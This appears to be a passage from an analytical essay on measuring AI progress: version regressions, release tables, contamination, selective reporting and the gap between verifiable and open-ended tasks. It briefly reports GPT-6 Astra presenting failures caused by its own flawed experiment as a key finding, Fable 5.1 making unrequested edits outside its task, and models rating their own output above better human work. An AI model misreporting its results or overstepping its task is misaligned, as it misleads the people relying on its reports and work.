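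About three-quarters of the fall came from losing the benefit of written reasoning, so it does not mean that GPT-4 lost most of its mathematical ability. The prompts told the models to think step by step, but the June version largely stopped doing so, and its average response on the prime number test shrank from 638 characters to 4. When the prompts left out that instruction, accuracy fell only from 59.6% to 51.0%. The June version also called nearly every number composite (not prime), which scores about 50% when half the numbers are prime.

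Whatever its cause, the loss affected anyone whose software depended on the March version. But Chen and colleagues found that the June version of GPT-4 was better at questions that require combining several facts, while GPT-3.5 got worse at them.

### Small declines in Claude Fable 5.1

Recent release documents report smaller declines, which are harder to interpret. If a new model were exactly as good as the old one on 20 independent tests, and each test had a 2.5% chance of falsely showing a significant decline, there would be a 40% chance of at least one false decline. Testers who search a long table for declines therefore need a stricter threshold for significance.

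In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.1 beat its predecessor, Fable 5, on most evaluations. It scored lower on several:

| Test | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 | Complication |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 1.1 Main (coding) | 53.5% | 50.9% | Fable 5.1 was slightly ahead at low and medium effort |
| GDP.pdf, with tools (professional documents) | 87.1% | 85.1% | without tools, the score rose from 82.7% to 85.4% |
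| HealthBench Professional, adjusted for length | 63.3% | 62.1% | the unadjusted score rose from 68.9% to 74.2% |
| Toolathlon (office software and other tools) | 79.3% | 77.8% | only Fable 5.1 had its safeguards on |
| ARC-AGI-1 (visual puzzles) | 98.5% | 97.5% | both scores are close to the maximum |

Any of these gaps could be due to chance. FrontierCode has 150 tasks, so a score near 50% could have a standard error of 4 points or more. But Anthropic found a cause for the FrontierCode decline. At high effort, Fable 5.1 sometimes made small unrequested changes, such as adding a comment to a neighboring file, and any edit outside the task counts as a failure. It kept getting better at solving the programming problem itself as effort increased. This would be a regression for a customer who wants limited edits, but perhaps not for one who only wants working code.

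The HealthBench result depends on whether long answers should lose marks. On factual questions without search, the new model gave more right answers and more wrong ones than its predecessor. Its net score was slightly lower, within the margin of error, but it would have scored higher than its predecessor if wrong answers had not lost marks.

Safeguards complicate the Toolathlon comparison. Anthropic releases each of these models in two forms, Fable for general use and Mythos with fewer restrictions for vetted users, and the 79.3% is for Mythos 5. Safety filters ended four of Fable 5.1's 324 attempts, which counted as failures. If all four had succeeded, Fable 5.1 would have scored 79.0%, almost the same as Mythos 5. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%, even though they are the same underlying model, but chance may explain part of that gap. *Claude Fable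 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organizations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because of similar policies, and that testers could not easily tell when they were getting a weaker model under the same name.

Scores on individual tasks within a benchmark can also move in different directions. On FrontierSWE v2, the average score rose from 0.48 to 0.57 and the median task score from 0.41 to 0.56, but Fable 5 still did better on a few tasks. With five attempts per task, some of those reversals may be due to luck.

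### The clean sweep by Claude Fable 5.2

In November, Anthropic's release table for the next version, Fable 5.2, showed it ahead of Fable 5.1 on all 14 benchmarks. The gains ranged from 4.6 points on the office test AA-Briefcase to 37.3 on a robotics simulation. An unchanged model would lead on all 14 independent tests by chance about once in 16,000 tries, so the table is very strong evidence of improvement overall.

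The table is much weaker evidence that nothing got worse. It has no error bars, and it includes only one of the five tests from the previous comparison, FrontierCode, in a newer version. Developers choose which tests to report, so customers can't assume that unlisted tasks improved too.

The result also depends on which older model a customer uses. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, still prefers Claude Opus 5.5 for editing and sees little difference between it and Fable 5.2 for most everyday purposes. Someone switching from Opus 5.5 might therefore get worse results on a task where someone upgrading from Fable 5.1 would get better ones.

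### Outperforming professionals in every occupation

A model can improve on every task and still be far below professional standard on many of them. A milestone in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) shows how much "every" demands when it applies to a level of skill. To meet it, a commercially available AI system must:

- outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, judged by 2025 performance
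- do so on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in each occupation
- cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labor.

The definition allows some failures within each occupation, but the system must qualify in every occupation. Even a system that did better than the best accountants, lawyers and programmers would miss the milestone if it fell short in one small profession. If a system had an independent 95% chance of qualifying in each of the 44 occupations in GDPval, it would have only about a 10% chance of qualifying in all of them.

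The institute surveyed its panel in April and May 2026. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records, also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected a narrower milestone much sooner. The median expert gave even odds that a model would complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time by 2030, and the median superforecaster said 2028. AI may already have reached this milestone. METR's latest results put the best 50% horizon at about a working week, and the 50% horizon is usually five times the 80% horizon, which would make the 80% horizon about eight hours. The panel may also have predicted too late a date for the broader milestone,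 but rapid progress in software is limited evidence of that, because that date depends on the occupation where AI improves last.

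## What the tests leave out

AI may improve last at work that hardly any benchmark contains. Benchmark designers prefer tasks that a computer can run many times and score cheaply, which rules out much of what people do for a living. Even GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, which use paid human graders, leave out work that involves talking to a client.

### How tasks get into tests

A task is verifiable if a program can check the result quickly, as with code that must pass a set of tests or a mathematics problem with a numerical answer. Such tasks are convenient for training as well as testing, because reinforcement learning needs a reward for each attempt and the program that scores the test can supply it with almost no extra effort. No program can score a hospital's staffing plan this way, because the plan's faults may take months to appear.

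METR noted that the nine benchmarks it compared mostly left out the skills of managers and nurses. Because benchmarks leave out such skills, METR expects them to be easier for AI than real work in the same field, even if no test question has leaked into the training data. The omissions affect forecasts because the date when AI can automate a whole field depends on the last skills it acquires. METR could not say whether AI's performance on real tasks trails its benchmark performance by a constant factor or improves at a slower rate.

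This kind of selection can distort both the level of a score and its growth. In an invented example, verifiable tasks make up 40% of all work but 90% of the test.

| | Share of all work | Share of the test | Old model passes | New model passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verifiable tasks | 40% | 90% | 80% | 95% |
| Open-ended tasks | 60% | 10% | 20% | 25% |
| Test score | | | 74% | 88% |
| Coverage of all work | | | 44% | 53% |

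The test overstates coverage by 30 points for the old model and 35 for the new one. It also shows a 14-point gain when coverage rose by only 9 points.

Real measurements of progress may have the same bias. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster growth on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Developers had deliberately trained models for those fields, where programs can check the answers. Progress did not speed up in the same way on WeirdML V2, where models work without external tools, a setup recent training had not focused on. But the data for that benchmark cover only about a year before reasoning models appeared, so Epoch AI could easily have missed a change.

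Some tests leave out work for reasons other than how hard it is to score. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that it is a mistake to choose fields by their share of GDP or from O\*NET, as GDPval did. They argue that many tasks are not worth the price of a top model, so a test of top models should cover the fields where those models will matter most. Their 206 tasks come from 11 fields, including chip design, biology and quantitative trading, and deliberately omit government and real estate. This is a reasonable way to find out which model a trading firm should buy, but it can't support a claim about work in general, because the designers chose the fields for the value they expect from AI.

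### Contamination and training toward tests

Contamination means that a benchmark's questions or answers have entered a model's training data. Suppose a model has memorized a share c of the questions and always gets those right, and that it would score p on questions it had never seen:

reported score = c + (1 − c) × p

If p is 60% and c is 10%, the model scores 64%. The extra four points are enough to change the order of the leading models in many release tables.

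Testers can prevent most contamination by keeping questions private, as the Remote Labor Index does with most of its projects. But a developer can still train a model toward a private test by having it practice on similar tasks. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) compares this to preparing a student for the SAT, a US college entrance exam.

The essay *How to game the METR plot* explains how a developer could game METR's original time-horizon suite. Most of the tasks longer than a minute came from a set called HCAST, and METR had published a description of each one. Only six samples fell between two and four hours, most of them cybersecurity contests. Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed all six. The essay suggests that Anthropic may have been cautious about training in cybersecurity because of its potential for misuse. If a model trained on such contests then solved four of the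 six, its success rate in that range would rise from 0% to 67%, even if it had not improved at any other kind of software work. The essay shows that the suite could be gamed this way, but offers no evidence that any developer did so on purpose.

The broader checks described earlier found modest effects. There was a small difference, possibly due to chance, between benchmarks that developers report and those they don't, and rankings on two mathematics tests changed after every model was trained for the tests. So training models for tests probably affects the order of closely matched models more than it exaggerates AI's overall progress.

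### Which results developers publish

Developers have many more scores than they put in a release table. When METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, Anthropic supplied scores on 212 benchmarks. The release table for Claude Fable 5.2, about two months later, had 14 rows.

Suppose a new model improved on 170 of 212 benchmarks and got worse on the other 42. Its developer could fill a 14-row table with improvements. If an outsider drew the 14 benchmarks at random, the chance that all of them would show improvement is only about 4%. Nothing suggests that Anthropic picked its rows to hide declines, and its system card for Fable 5.1 reported several. But a reader who sees only the table cannot tell whether a model improved on every benchmark or on only four-fifths of them.

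Outside evaluators reduce this problem but don't remove it. METR based its assessment of Mythos 5.1 primarily on information from Anthropic and had access to the model for ten business days. Anthropic could also review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text. In *Did Google's AI agents really build an operating system for $916?*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) use one developer's striking demonstration to argue for independent evaluation.

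### METR's judgment tasks

Some researchers have begun to test open-ended work directly. Kinniment and colleagues included tasks that depend on judgment in METR's November 2026 update, alongside the software tasks behind the new time horizons. Newsroom America, summarizing a report in MIT Technology Review, describes two of them:

- Models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's researchers scored the designs.
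- Models scored philosophical arguments, and METR compared their performance with that of people.

The models did worse than people at scoring the arguments. METR's employees considered none of the models' designs useful, yet METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this kind of task, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Both can be true if a design can meet the bar without being good enough for METR to use. The safer reading is that the designs were not yet useful but had improved noticeably in a year.

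These tasks are a narrow sample. METR chose them because they are relevant to automating AI research, so they provide little evidence of whether AI has the judgment a nurse or a manager needs. The design scores also depend on the standards of one organization's staff. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

### Epoch AI's test on its own work

Epoch AI gives models tasks that its employees do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. People use a rubric for each task to grade the results against the standard Epoch sets for its staff. A score of 100% means that Epoch could safely hand the task over to the model.

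In October 2026, Hong and colleagues reported that the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each averaged 65%. They stress that work that scores 65% has failed the task, because a manager would reject it or send it back. The models may also have met the easier items on the rubric. For example, they could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into experiments someone could run.

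One failure shows why such work is hard to grade automatically. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and allowed them too little text to work with, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A program that checked only whether the experiment had run and the report was complete might have passed it. In a design task, Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart despite having many examples of Epoch's style, while Epoch's designer made a clean, simple one. Models generally did better on clearly defined tasks such as coding and data analysis than on tasks that required judgment or picking up a pattern from examples.

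The November round tested six models, including newer versions from both developers. Two Claude models matched a contractor at analyzing a data center, but Hong found that no model met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points behind Claude Fable 5.2, although the two are roughly level at the top of the ECI. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, keep their first attempt and miss the most important findings. They also rated their own output above better work by people.

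Anthropic's best score rose from 65% to 82% in about a month while OpenAI's did not change, assuming the tasks and grading were the same in both rounds. But on GDPx, Kan and colleagues ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first, despite its poor results in software engineering. Which of the two models looks better therefore depends on who chose the tasks.

The finding that no model passed any task depends partly on how the tasks were chosen and scored. Hong and colleagues had removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If testers drop each task once AI can do it, the pass rate will stay near zero however fast AI improves. An all-or-nothing standard also hides progress. As with the earlier ten-step job, a model that meets each of ten independent rubric items 82% of the time would meet all ten only 14%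 of the time.

### Results from inside OpenAI

OpenAI has data on tasks that its employees gave to AI agents in the course of their own research. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports three of the November figures:

| Kind of task | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Checking on training runs | 79% |
| Research tasks that take a person two to four hours | 46% |
| Complex coding for inference (running a trained model) | 25% |

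The 46% figure implies a 50% time horizon of roughly two or three hours on this work, far below the one-working-week horizon that METR found for GPT-6 Astra. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI said that its models do worse on employees' tasks than on the easier and more verifiable tasks in METR's original suite, and people disagree about why.

Verifiability cannot be the whole explanation, because agents failed at three-quarters of the work on inference code, which programs can usually test. Real tasks also tend to be longer, depend on more context and come with vaguer instructions, and OpenAI's figures do not separate these causes. METR earlier found that agents did worse when people judged the whole result than when a program checked it, which is more direct evidence of a problem with verifiable scoring.

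In September, OpenAI had announced that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This is compatible with a 46% success rate on much shorter tasks, because the announcement describes work the system can do, while the later figure is an average over a class of tasks. OpenAI added that people still set research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. That fits the view that AI is weaker at open-ended work, but OpenAI might also keep people in those roles to preserve control.

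### Whether the gap is growing

In a November 2026 essay, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. They expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think the pace of AI's effects will depend more on changes in people and organizations.

One reason to expect the gap to grow is how developers train models. Reinforcement learning has driven much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics, but it is harder to use where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a research direction. Developers can have a second model grade open-ended answers, but Hong found that models prefer their own output to better human work, so such a grader may reward the wrong things.

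Naam also argues that the gap is widening. Extrapolating from benchmarks, Naam puts the longest 80% time horizon on September 1 at 26.7 hours, which is 133 times the estimate for OpenAI's internal work (about 12 minutes) and 177 times the estimate for Google's (about 9 minutes). Some of the difference probably comes from the extrapolation. METR's latest results suggest an 80% horizon of about eight hours, which would reduce the ratio for OpenAI to about 40. The gap would still be very large, but there would be weaker evidence that it is widening.

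The opposing argument is that open-ended skills improve in the same way, but later. In METR's 2025 comparison, computer use trailed software and mathematics by about two years but improved at a similar rate. The best automation rate on the Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in 13 months, even though much of that work is hard to check automatically. METR's ratings of evaluation designs and Epoch's scores for Claude also rose. However, METR could study only one field with short horizons, so it could not tell whether such fields usually catch up or stagnate.

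Both sides could be describing the same data. Suppose open-ended work reaches every level exactly two years after verifiable work, and horizons in both double every four months:

| | Verifiable work | Open-ended work | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 hours | about 2 minutes | about 2 hours |
| Two years later | 128 hours | 2 hours | 126 hours |

The difference in hours has grown enormously, but the ratio is still 64 to 1 and the delay is still two years. Researchers could settle more of the dispute by measuring the delay, which is the number of months AI takes to meet a standard on open-ended tasks after meeting a comparable one on verifiable tasks. If the delay keeps getting longer, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan are right in the sense that matters most for forecasts. Current evidence shows a large gap but not how the delay is changing, since METR's design ratings and Epoch's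 staff-work scores each compare only two points in time.

### What a random sample would add

A random sample of tasks from real work, kept private until the test, would remove several of these biases. Nobody could favor tasks that are easy to score, and developers could not train on the answers. Testers could also report a valid margin of error. With 400 tasks and a pass rate near 50%, the margin is about 5 points either way, whether the sample is drawn from a hundred thousand tasks or a hundred million.

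The main obstacle is cost. At the Remote Labor Index's average price of $633 a project, buying 400 finished projects for comparison would cost about $250,000. If three experts each spent an hour on every result, roughly as in GDPval, grading would take 1,200 hours for each model. Many academics were already shocked in 2024 that the science test GPQA cost $100,000, according to the LessWrong post *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*. The post argues that tests get more expensive as models improve, because testers need harder tasks and more skilled people to attempt them.

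Finding weak areas takes far more tasks than estimating an average. Measuring performance in one occupation to within 10 points takes about 100 tasks, so covering all 923 occupations with O\*NET task lists would take 92,300. At seven hours each, the human versions alone would require about 320 years of full-time work.

Testers can save money by sampling verifiable and open-ended tasks separately, then weighting the results by each kind's share of all work. In the earlier example, the old model passed 80% of verifiable tasks and 20% of open-ended ones, so weights of 40% and 60% give the correct coverage of 44%. But if the test has 90 verifiable tasks and only 10 open-ended ones, the standard error is about 8 points, compared with 4 points for a test with 40 verifiable and 60 open-ended tasks. Weighting can correct the bias, but a precise estimate still requires many of the more expensive open-ended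 tasks.

Private tasks also become less reliable as tests once they have been used. To test a model that runs only on its developer's servers, testers have to send the tasks there, so they need either a strict agreement with the developer about handling the data or a fresh sample of tasks each time.

Some work may be impossible to turn into a test. A commenter on another LessWrong post, *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark METR*, says that several researcher-years went into collecting an incomplete set of human completion times for METR's suites, and that most tasks that take people more than 16 hours are not fully self-contained. A manager's work over three months depends on colleagues, private information and earlier decisions, and nobody can rerun those three months for each new model. Researchers could instead assign AI to some teams at random and compare their results with other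 teams'. Such a trial would measure how much AI helps people with the work, rather than how much of it AI can do alone.
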